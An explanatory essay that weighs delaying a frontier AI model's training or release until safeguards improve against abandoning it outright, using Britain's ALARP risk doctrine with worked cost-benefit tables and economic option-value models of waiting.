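# Delaying a frontier AI model until its safeguards mature, compared with giving it up for good

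## Waiting and giving up as two different decisions

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, announced that it was delaying the training of its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making an AI system behave in line with human values and intent). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

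A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to go ahead with can delay it until its safeguards mature or give it up for good. Giving it up sacrifices much more, so a danger that justifies a delay may not justify giving up. The two decisions are easy to confuse because both initially keep the model out of use.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include alignment training, classifiers that detect and block misuse, monitoring of what the model does, containment that keeps it away from outside systems, and protection of its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief could copy to run the model. Deferral means postponing a stage of a model's life with the intention of resuming once the developer passes a stated test, called the end condition.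 Forgoing means deciding never to train or release the model, so that the world loses its benefits rather than getting them late.

A developer can delay a model at four points: before training starts, before its own staff use the finished model, before the model helps to build its successor, and before general release. Anthropic's measures affected all four, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a company trains a model and withholds it only from customers, the weights can still be stolen and the model can still do damage from inside the company. Delaying training avoids both risks for as long as the delay lasts.

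### What waiting keeps and giving up loses

The plainest difference between waiting and giving up is how much of the model's benefit people lose. Suppose a model would do a steady amount of good, *b* a year, for *T* years, until something better replaces it. If it is given up, people lose all of that good, *bT*. If it is delayed by *d* years and its replacement is delayed equally, they get the same *bT*, only later. If the replacement still arrives on its original date, they lose *bd*. To illustrate this last case, a six-week delay to a model with a useful life of one year would lose about 12 per cent of the good it would have done, compared with 100 per cent if it were abandoned.

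Even a delay that goes exactly to plan permanently gives up some benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), puts medicine first among the benefits he expects from AI, and a treatment that arrives late cannot help a patient who has already died.

Giving up a model removes all the risk it would have posed, which waiting cannot do. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reminds its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the only way to eliminate an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity. A developer that waits removes the risk for the length of the wait, and afterwards carries whatever risk the better safeguards leave. Comparing only the costs of the two options therefore misses the difference in how much risk they remove.

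Waiting and giving up also differ in which options remain afterwards. A developer that waits can later proceed, wait again or give up, whereas giving up by definition rules out proceeding later. In practice, finality comes in degrees. A company that deletes a model's weights can train another, and a company that resolves never to build a certain kind of model can change its mind or come under new management that reverses the decision. How final such a resolution is depends on what holds the company to it. Waiting isn't perfectly reversible either, because the developer can't recover the lost time and competitors may have used it.

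Keeping the decision open is valuable mostly because of what people learn in the meantime. Suppose researchers discover six months later that a danger was much smaller than they feared, or find a reliable way to detect it. A developer that waited can act on the discovery, but one that gave up the model for good has no decision about it left to change. This advantage depends on somebody doing the research. A company that stops its work and simply waits still bears the losses from the delay but learns little.

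Waiting before training is the safest way to wait, but it probably reveals the least about the particular model. Engineers can test a trained model under containment, whereas before training they can examine only its predecessors and the safeguards that will surround it.

### How each decision can turn into the other

Deferring a model differs from forgoing it because deferral has an end condition, and a badly chosen condition can remove that difference. If a developer promises to resume only once a model carries no risk at all, it has in effect given the model up, because no model will ever pass. A sensible condition can have the same result if nobody works towards meeting it. The developer may also meet the condition too late. In the arithmetic above, once *d* has grown as long as *T* and the replacement has arrived on time, the delay has lost exactly as much as abandonment would have.

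An announcement sometimes leaves it unclear whether a company has delayed a model or given it up. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. That explains the halt but does not yet set a test for resuming the rollout, and without such a test an outsider cannot tell a long delay from a quiet abandonment.

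A ban can also amount to a delay. Amodei wants legislation to slow AI development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the words that ABC News quotes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could stop training, internal use or commercial release where they judged the risk unacceptable. Because the prohibition lapses when the improvements arrive, it is in substance a delay that the state imposes and whose end condition the state can check. A ban means giving the model up only if it has no end condition, or one that nobody can meet.

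Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that his company would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Waiting for safeguards makes sense only to a developer that thinks adequate safeguards are attainable. One that lost this belief but kept deferring would be gradually giving up the model, and might resume by mistake. Much therefore depends on who judges whether the condition for ending the delay has been met, which for the November 2026 delay is Anthropic.

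### The British test for how much precaution is enough

A developer may accept all this and still not know how much it ought to sacrifice for safety. For dangerous workplaces, British law answers that question with a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side wall fell and killed him. The wall had a hidden defect and no timber support. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, mine owners had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises the judgment as holding that an owner in breach could escape civil liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been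 reasonably practicable.

The National Coal Board argued that the wall had seemed firm, and that if this roadway needed support then so did every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument. The question was whether to shore up the roadways that needed it, and the Board had not assessed which ones did. It had in effect used the cost of the most extensive precaution as a reason for taking none. An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing that only abandoning a model would make the public safe, and that abandonment would be ruinous, without addressing the cost of a delay.

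Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice that the precaution demands, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit the precaution only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Because the list includes time, the test can cover a precaution that consists of waiting, although HSE has more specific rules about which costs of a stoppage count. The owner has to make the comparison before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost deserves.

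Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution when its cost, *C*, is smaller than *B*, the money value of the harm it prevents. Under ALARP, the duty-holder (the person or company with the legal duty) must take the precaution unless *C* is greater than *kB*, where *k*, the disproportion factor, is a number larger than one. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. An ordinary analyst would reject it, but with a disproportion factor of five, the duty-holder would have to adopt it at any cost up to £5 million.

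No court or regulator has set a fixed value for the factor. HSE tells its inspectors that the factor should rise with the risk, but it offers no formula and acknowledges that there is no authoritative case law on the point. It gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, where the factor is a matter of judgement.

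HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Above the tolerability limit, where the unacceptable region begins, an activity may not go on whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below the limit, people tolerate a risk for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided the duty-holder keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that the regulator does not usually ask for further action to reduce them.

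For deaths HSE attaches rough numbers to these borders:

| Border | Who bears the risk | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerability limit | A worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Tolerability limit | A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Tolerability limit | People near one major industrial site | An accident killing 50 or more, 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Start of the broadly acceptable region | Workers and the public | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

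HSE means these figures as guidelines, and it admits that the limits for individuals seldom decide a case because most industries do far better. British construction workers, for example, died at a rate of about 1 in 21,000 a year in 1999/2000. The figure for accidents with many deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE doubts that it holds even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It would therefore be rash to apply any of these numbers directly to frontier models, though this objection does not extend to the framework's structure. As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

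Under that structure, an activity above the limit usually may not go ahead until someone has modified it, which is in effect a deferral. But HSE recognises that society may refuse some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely those consequences are. If a frontier model were a hazard of that kind, no improvement in safeguards short of certainty would bring it back under the limit, and the developer would have to forgo it. Amodei plainly does not think it is such a hazard. He writes that the risks of AI can never reach zero but that the right choices can make them very small. His company has a commercial interest in that view, and its critics need not share it.

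Below the limit, the cost of a precaution matters, and so does the timing of the decision. HSE expects duty-holders to reassess a risk when new knowledge or techniques appear, and accepts that controls should tighten if a hazard proves worse than people thought and may relax if it proves milder. A precaution can thus be grossly disproportionate this year and reasonably practicable the next, because someone has found a cheaper way to get the same safety. For a developer whose risk is below the limit, the benefits postponed by waiting or destroyed by giving up the model are part of the sacrifice, if the law counts them at all.

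## How reasonable-practicability rules count a delay and an abandonment

British practice counts some of the benefits lost in a stoppage and ignores others. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* sets out which costs and benefits a duty-holder may count when it argues that a further precaution would cost too much. HSE had chemical plants and oil platforms in mind, so the checklist applies to a frontier model only by analogy. The analogy is useful because a delay is a kind of stoppage, and HSE has had to decide how to value the losses from stoppages.

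### Whose losses count

A duty-holder may count what it spends on installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, and on training people to use it. It may also count business lost during a shutdown, provided it shuts down solely to put the measure in place. A developer that holds a model back for six weeks to fit better safeguards could count the revenue it loses in that time. It could also count any continuing costs of the safeguards, for instance if a classifier slows down every answer.

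HSE lets the duty-holder count only the costs that are necessary and sufficient to reduce the risk, minus any savings, such as damage it will no longer have to repair. If lost production is a strong reason for refusing a measure, the duty-holder has to show that it would still be justified in refusing if the work were done during planned downtime. AI developers may have similar downtime, for example between large training runs. A developer that called a six-week stop too expensive would first have to explain why the safety work could not be done then.

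Lack of money is no defence. HSE disregards both the duty-holder's ability to pay and the project's financial viability, because it wants to hold every firm to the same standard. The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, likewise sets the criterion as what is reasonably practicable, "not reasonably affordable". Under this standard, a start-up that would run out of cash during a delay would have to delay as long as a company with years of reserves.

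The rule with the largest effect on AI is that HSE counts only costs that fall on the duty-holder, not costs to the public. It does count harm prevented to anybody as a benefit, including deaths, injuries, evacuations and environmental damage. If a developer delays a model, the analysis would therefore include an accident that the delay spares a bystander but leave out the harm to a patient whose treatment arrives late because of it.

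One possible way round this is HSE's requirement that a duty-holder offset any risk that a measure shifts onto other people. If a factory installs an extractor fan, it must deduct the harm to neighbours who now breathe the fumes from the benefit to its workers. A developer might argue that its delay shifts a risk onto untreated patients in the same way. That stretches the rule a long way, since the safeguard did not make the patients ill, and HSE's examples all involve dangers that the safety measure itself creates or moves.

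### Output lost and output deferred

A sacrifice, as HSE uses the word, is a cost that the duty-holder cannot recover. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform is still there when they finish, so the operator may not count it as lost production. The operator may count "interest" on the postponed output, the platform's operating costs during the work, and any rise in operating costs at the end of the platform's life. The full value of the output counts only if it is permanently lost. Whether output is treated as postponed or lost depends on whether the plant's life is limited by operating time or calendar time.

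Like the oilfield, model weights do not wear out. A model's commercial life ends when something better arrives, however long the model has been on sale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found in 2026 that the median model stayed at the top of its capability index for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a model's lead. But a model can go on earning after it loses first place, and a company that postpones its whole series of models also postpones the successor that would have replaced this one, so the revenue it loses depends mainly on its rivals.

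For society, by contrast, a delay defers most of the benefit, because a drug that arrives two months late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. Rather oddly, HSE counts only the losses of the developer, which is the party more likely to lose its output permanently.

### A worked example

HSE illustrates its method with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values the harm at 2003 prices and multiplies it by the annual chance and the number of years, which gives £9,283 as the value of eliminating the risk. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

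For a model in use for one year, and counting only deaths, the same calculation is

*B* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *N* × *V*

where *p*₀ is the chance of an accident that year without the precaution, *p*₁ the chance with it, *N* the number of people the accident would kill, and *V* the value of preventing one death. The ceiling, meaning the most that the developer must spend, is *kB*. The checklist put *V* at £1,336,800 in 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which HSE updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 at 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 represents the human cost and the rest financial costs such as lost output.

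A hypothetical model would earn £50 million a week for one year, or £2,600 million in all. With its current safeguards, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance during that year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. A six-week delay would let the developer improve the safeguards and cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. On average, the delay would prevent 80 deaths, a benefit valued at £181 million, and giving up the model would prevent 100, a benefit valued at £226 million.

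The delay costs £300 million if the six weeks of output are lost. If the output is instead deferred to the end of the model's life, a year later, the developer may count only the interest on that sum. HSE names no rate for this, but it expects duty-holders to discount future costs at 3.5 per cent or more. At 3.5 per cent, the interest is £10.5 million, before any running costs.

The rules of thumb HSE records for the disproportion factor date from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The risk here is high, so the table uses 10. It also gives results for an accident that would kill far fewer people and for one that would kill everyone.

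| Deaths in the accident | Ceiling for the delay | Delay if output is lost (£300m) | Delay if output is deferred (£10.5m) | Ceiling for giving up | Giving up (£2,600m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £18.1m | Too costly | Required | £22.6m | Too costly |
| 100,000 | £1,811m | Required | Required | £2,264m | Too costly, narrowly |
| 8 billion | £145 trillion | Required | Required | £181 trillion | Required |

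For the accident that kills 100,000, the delay passes comfortably however the output is classified, and it would still pass with a factor of 2. For the accident that kills 1,000, a company could honestly reach either answer, depending mainly on the classification. The delay passes only if less than 3 per cent of the six weeks' output is truly lost. It would also fail if the developer could justify an interest rate above about 6 per cent, or if keeping its staff and computers going during the wait cost more than £7.6 million.

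The example probably understates the value of waiting, because it counts only the protection the safeguards provide for one model. HSE wants duty-holders to count all the benefits of a measure, and a better classifier or monitoring system may protect the next model as well. HSE also discounts future health and safety benefits at an effective rate of only 1.5 per cent a year, because it takes the view that people value safety more as they grow richer. Preventing a death in ten years' time therefore keeps about 86 per cent of its value, compared with about 71 per cent for a cost incurred then.

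Abandonment fails in the middle row by only 15 per cent, which is too little to rely on. In HSE's plant example, injuries added 39 per cent to the value of the deaths. The same addition here would raise the ceiling for abandonment to about £3,140 million, which is more than it would cost. HSE also warns that the inputs to such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a developer could hardly claim to know the chance of a catastrophe more precisely than that. Unless the duty-holder has used the extreme value, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than a factor of three is not a compelling reason to reject a measure.

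The result also depends on the starting point. HSE normally compares each option with the present situation and expects the duty-holder to choose the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. If giving up the model passed that test, HSE would expect it instead of the delay, because giving up leaves no risk and the delay leaves a small one. But for an installation still under construction, HSE starts from an option it already knows is reasonably practicable and asks whether anything further is worth adding. An unreleased model is more like a plant under construction than one already running.

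Abandonment looks much worse when the delay is the starting point. The better safeguards have already prevented 80 of the 100 expected deaths, so giving up prevents only 20 more. Its ceiling falls to £453 million, but its additional cost is at least £2,300 million, about five times the ceiling and outside HSE's threefold margin. The best argument from this arithmetic for treating the two decisions differently is that once waiting has removed most of the risk, giving up costs nearly as much as before and prevents far fewer deaths.

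What counts as reasonably practicable also depends on how far a project has advanced. HSE accepts that an existing plant may carry more risk than a new one, because adding safety equipment later costs more than designing it in. By analogy, a developer that waits before training would have to meet the standard for new plant. One that trains first could argue that the best safeguards are now too expensive to add, so regulators have reason to ask before training which safeguards are reasonably practicable.

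### What overrides the calculation

"Too costly" in the table does not mean that the developer may release the model, because HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk. The invented model's starting risk is five times HSE's guideline limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with many deaths. If the guideline applied, the developer would have to reduce the risk before release even in the first row, where a delay with lost output costs many times its ceiling.

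The limits conflict when applied to AI, however, because HSE has one kind for individuals and another for accidents with many victims. If the 100,000 deaths could fall anywhere in a world of 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 80 million a year, far below the 1 in a million at which HSE's broadly acceptable region begins. The same model would be well inside that region under the individual limit but intolerable under the limit for accidents with many victims.

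If the accident would kill everyone, the conflict disappears. Each person then faces the full 1 in 1,000 chance of death, ten times HSE's limit for a member of the public. The improved safeguards reduce this only to 1 in 5,000, still twice the limit, so the six-week delay would not be enough. The developer would have to keep waiting until the chance fell below 1 in 10,000, and then keep reducing it for as long as further precautions were reasonably practicable. If it saw no prospect of meeting the limit, it would have to give the model up.

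HSE also does not let a duty-holder use a calculation to argue against relevant good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. If waiting for a certain standard of safeguards became accepted good practice in AI, a developer could no longer avoid waiting by showing that its own delay would be expensive. It also could not justify itself by pointing to rivals that do not wait, because HSE warns that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily a good one.

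Frontier AI has no such standard yet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the field lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. For new technology without them, NOPSEMA recommends a precautionary approach, in which the operator replaces uncertain estimates with conservative ones and gives safety controls more weight than economic considerations. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guidance note since withdrawn, told inspectors of major hazards to expect operators to adopt any measure that looked reasonable on its face if uncertainty was large or the worst case threatened many lives. It also set the disproportion factor at 10 or more on the border of the unacceptable region. A factor of 12 would be enough for abandonment to pass in the middle row of the table.

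NOPSEMA also rejects what it calls "reverse ALARP", in which an operator removes a protection because the savings outweigh the extra risk. A developer that promised to wait for a particular safeguard and then resumed without it because waiting had become expensive would be making the same kind of argument. It could properly resume early if the danger proved smaller than it had feared, or if it found another safeguard that worked as well.

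### Whether giving up is a precaution at all

One might object that nobody should do the ALARP calculation for abandonment at all. On this view, ALARP covers how safely to carry on an activity, not whether to carry it on. Either the tolerability limit determines whether the activity may continue, or lawmakers and society have already judged it worth having.

HSE's guidance gives this view some support. Where a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE accepts that it may be unable to block the business by refusing the design, and may only be able to insist that the owner make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. A regulator who reasons this way can require an AI company to wait for better safeguards, but cannot use the same rule to tell it to stop making AI.

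HSE's cost rules also suit a decision to delay better than a decision to abandon, because they leave out the public's loss. Suppose the invented model would give the public benefits worth £5,200 million over its year of use, beyond what people pay for it. If all of those benefits arrive six weeks late, the public loses only £21 million in interest at 3.5 per cent, so leaving that out barely changes the case for a delay. If the developer gives the model up, the public loses the whole £5,200 million, which is two-thirds of the total cost of abandonment. The calculation still leaves this out, so it is a poor way to decide whether to abandon the model.

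Ending an activity can sometimes count as a precaution, so the objection goes too far if it rules this out. NOPSEMA's list of ways to prevent harm puts removing the hazard first and substituting something less hazardous second. HSE can use its enforcement powers to prevent further work on a design that does not reduce risks enough. It also expects that a business will rarely have only one workable design, because there are usually several ways to achieve the same purpose.

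Much therefore depends on how the activity is defined. If the activity is running this particular model, giving up the model ends it. If the activity is selling AI services, giving up one model in favour of a safer one is substitution, which is an ordinary precaution and costs much less. If a safer replacement would earn £40 million a week where the original earned £50 million, the sacrifice is £520 million rather than £2,600 million. That is well below the £2,264 million ceiling, but not far above the £453 million ceiling that applies once the developer has agreed to wait.

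The bottom row of the table is harder to dismiss. Abandonment passes there by an enormous margin, and would still pass at much lower probabilities. With 8 billion lives at stake, giving up a model worth £2,600 million is reasonably practicable unless the yearly chance of the accident is below about 1 in 70 million. At 1 in a million, a level of individual risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, the developer would still have to give up the model under this calculation.

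Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity of the harm appear infinite. They think ALARP relieves this difficulty, because a developer might still deploy once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This fails if the harm is infinite, because any reduction in its probability then has infinite value, and no cost can be disproportionate to that. The example shows that even when the harm is large but finite, ALARP favours giving up the model for as long as any appreciable risk remains.

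A separate rule limits this calculation. HSE expects duty-holders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, so a company does not have to close because somebody has imagined a catastrophe. The limit is only partial, because HSE adds that whether to consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences. Somebody still has to judge whether the extinction scenario is serious before doing the calculation, and that judgement will decide the outcome.

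The conceptual argument is therefore right about where the decision to end a whole activity belongs, but wrong if it implies that the balance could never favour ending one. In ordinary industry, the balance seldom raises the question of ending an activity. HSE's chemical company would have to spend at most about £93,000 to eliminate its explosion risk, and nobody would close a working plant for that. The question does arise for AI because some people think the possible harm has no practical upper bound.

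### When the delay has no date for its end

A critic could accept all this and still say that a long delay amounts to abandonment. If the developer may wait for years, or until it passes a test that it might never pass, calling the wait a precaution merely brings into the ALARP balance something that would otherwise be left out.

At a 3.5 per cent discount rate, a five-year delay reduces the present value of a model's output by about 16 per cent and a twenty-year delay by about half, whereas abandonment eliminates it. The length of a delay therefore does not prove the critic right by itself, at least where output is postponed rather than lost. The critic has a much better case where a model's earning life ends on a fixed date, whenever it is released. A one-year delay would use up the hypothetical model's entire earning life.

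Judging an open-ended delay also requires estimating the chance that the developer never resumes. In the example with 100,000 deaths, the delay remains reasonably practicable until that chance exceeds about 80 per cent, whether the six weeks' output is lost or deferred. For the accident that kills 1,000, the delay stops being reasonably practicable once that chance passes about 0.3 per cent, even if all the output is deferred. The critic's objection to waiting is therefore weak when the danger is very large but strong when it is moderate.

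HSE lets a duty-holder count the production it loses "during the delay", which implies that the delay will end. The developer does not need to know when, but it does need a test for resuming. A reactor, for example, may have no restart date but stay shut until its operator has produced a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the reactor is safe enough to run). Without such a test, the developer cannot estimate how long it will wait or how likely it is to resume, so it has no cost to weigh.

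### How AI researchers have used the principle

Work on frontier AI tends to mention ALARP as one of several ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss it alongside the tool they prefer, a fixed limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company whose risk estimate is above the limit adds safety measures and estimates again. It must hold the model back in the meantime, so the procedure is in effect a deferral. They leave open how far the cost of the extra measures should affect the limit, and call this one of the difficult normative choices in setting it. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they want the limits to inform decisions but not determine them. The same caution applies to the invented example above, whose probabilities are assumed.

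*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions delay separately from ALARP. It treats ALARP as a criterion for accepting a risk, and delay as one of several options, along with deployment, restriction and additional safeguards, that a company must choose between by some further method. It describes one such method, cost-benefit analysis, as poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure. HSE's shutdown rules instead include what a company loses by waiting in the test of whether a risk is low enough.

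Ziosi and colleagues also note that frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they must add safeguards, and do not estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. A company that knows only that its model has crossed such a threshold can decide to wait, but it cannot calculate *B*, so it cannot show that either waiting or giving up the model would be grossly disproportionate. Under British rules that would count against the company, which has the burden of proof.

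The fullest calculation in this literature concerns a much simpler system than a frontier model. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, studies a machine-learning model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The paper tests the model on 246 images and compares the expected cost of relying on the model alone, on a human inspector, or on the model with a human check whenever it reports a serious defect. It also estimates the value of further testing. For a batch of 100 welds with one type of defect, even perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth no more than £5,107.

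Di Francesco and colleagues consider the risk as low as reasonably practicable once further testing costs more than it is worth. This cost-benefit test lacks the bias towards safety that gross disproportion adds, so HSE's usual approach could require more testing. They do not discuss delay, but testing takes time. A developer following HSE's checklist would count the output it lost during the tests as a cost, along with the price of the tests themselves. If that output was only deferred, the developer would count just the interest.

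## When waiting has option value

Di Francesco and colleagues put a value on knowing more about a model before relying on it. Economists have valued delays in much the same way since the 1970s. If nobody can undo a decision, and whoever faces it will know more later, waiting can be worth something even when going ahead now looks profitable. Economists call this option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known, though some delays have none.

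### Wild land and widget factories

The theory began with land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) began by criticising studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. A reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarises their result: society should be slower to convert natural areas irreversibly when it is unsure how much it will value them in future. Society can build later on land it preserves now, but it cannot turn a building site back into wilderness. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, called this the irreversibility effect. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome should hold back, because building now would prevent the planner from using what people learn later.

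Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now yields an average profit of $600 in today's money. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it loses the first year's sale, but its average profit is $773. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to $173 for the option to wait.

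Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. It rejects the simpler rule that a firm invests whenever the expected profit is positive, and finds that option theory explains the size and timing of the investments. However, unlike a mine, which keeps its ore while it waits, an AI developer may lose its market.

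### An invented case

Suppose a developer has finished a model but cannot tell whether it is safe. The probability that it is safe is 0.8. Releasing a safe model now yields a gain of 100, while releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 300. On average, releasing now yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which is better than the 0 from never releasing. The developer could instead wait one period for tests to reveal whether the model is safe, although the delay would cut the gain from a safe model to 90. It would then release the model only if it were safe, so waiting yields 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average.

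| Decision | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 12 |
| Release now | 20 |
| Wait for a test that misses half the unsafe cases | 42 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 72 |

Economists use two measures of what the developer gains by waiting. Real option value, associated with Dixit and Pindyck, is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now, here 72 − 20 = 52. If it is positive, the developer should wait. Quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what the prospect of learning adds to the value of not acting yet. A developer that waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble for a smaller prize. That gamble is worth 12, so the prospect of learning adds 72 − 12 = 60. Quasi-option value is 8 higher than real option value because it leaves out the loss from delay.

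A positive quasi-option value does not always make waiting the better choice. If the delay cut the gain to 20 rather than 90, the information would still be worth 16, but the developer would do better to release now, which is worth 20. Waiting is better in this example as long as a safe model keeps more than a quarter of its original gain.

The advantage of waiting depends on three conditions. One is that the developer cannot undo a release without a large loss. If it could withdraw an unsafe model fast enough to limit the loss to 30 rather than 300, releasing now would yield 74, slightly more than waiting. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the general point that if a firm can reverse an investment, uncertainty does not affect when it should invest.

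For waiting to have option value, it must also produce information that could change the decision. A developer that stops work and runs no tests ends up with the 12 in the table. So does one that pays for excellent tests but would release the model whatever the results, for example because it had already promised the model to customers.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is poor. If the test misses half the unsafe models, waiting yields 72 − 0.1 × 300 = 42, still twice as much as releasing now. It could miss up to about 87 per cent of them before waiting lost its advantage. But if it misses half, a model that passes still has an 11 per cent chance of being unsafe. This calculation can show that waiting is better than releasing now, but not that the remaining risk is tolerable, which is a separate question under HSE's framework.

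Repeating the test helps only up to a point. Suppose each further round takes another period, cuts the gain by another 10 and catches half of the remaining unsafe models. One round yields 42, two yield 49 and three yield 48.5. The developer should test twice and then decide, because the delay from a third round loses more value than catching additional unsafe models adds.

All this assumes that the danger is substantial. With a perfect test and a loss of 300, the developer should wait only if the chance that the model is unsafe is above about 3 per cent. If the loss were 30,000, the threshold would be about 0.03 per cent. People who agree on the theory may therefore disagree about whether to wait because they differ about the size of the danger.

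The case also leaves out the possibility that a developer uses the wait to fix an unsafe model as well as to identify it. If the developer could fix half of the unsafe models in time, waiting for the perfect test would yield 81 rather than 72.

### Releases that a developer can take back

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models an AI company that can make two kinds of change. A "patch", such as fine-tuning or a price change, is cheap and easy to reverse, while a "pivot", such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. The company's technical standing, which outsiders cannot see directly, drifts at random. The company patches when its standing falls to a lower trigger level, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and does nothing in between. The result is a long wait, some patches, another wait and then a pivot, which Buhai regards as the observed rhythm of AI releases.

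The company in this model also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results, and its best strategy is to announce a short silence just before it acts. Buhai predicts that published results will become fewer and less varied before a major release and then jump, and he proposes a way to test this with evaluation cards and release notes. If he is right, a quiet spell before a release is ordinary commercial timing and doesn't tell outsiders that the company is delaying for safety.

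His result on debt shows how much reversibility matters. Debt can distort the timing of a company's pivot, but he calculates that the value lost is at most the expected cost to a new owner, after a default, of making the less reversible change. Debt does not affect the timing of patches if a new owner could make them for free and default is unlikely. He therefore recommends that regulators certify companies' ability to roll back a change, for example with canary rollouts, in which a company tries a new version on a few users first.

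The economic model leaves out catastrophes and measures welfare as the company's value plus the benefit to its buyers, so it is of little use for deciding how long to hold back a dangerous AI model. A company can also switch off an AI model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or reverse an attack already carried out with the model's help. Rollback therefore makes early release safer only against harms that build up slowly enough for the company to notice and stop them.

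### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will happen, and each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it will not.

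In simplified notation, a sector should switch once

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *G* is the extra output from switching now, *μ* the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, *λ* the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is to be one, *η* the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* what a stuck sector would lose from then on. As quiet years pass, *μ* falls and more sectors pass the test. The best path under reasonable conditions is slow at first and accelerates once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

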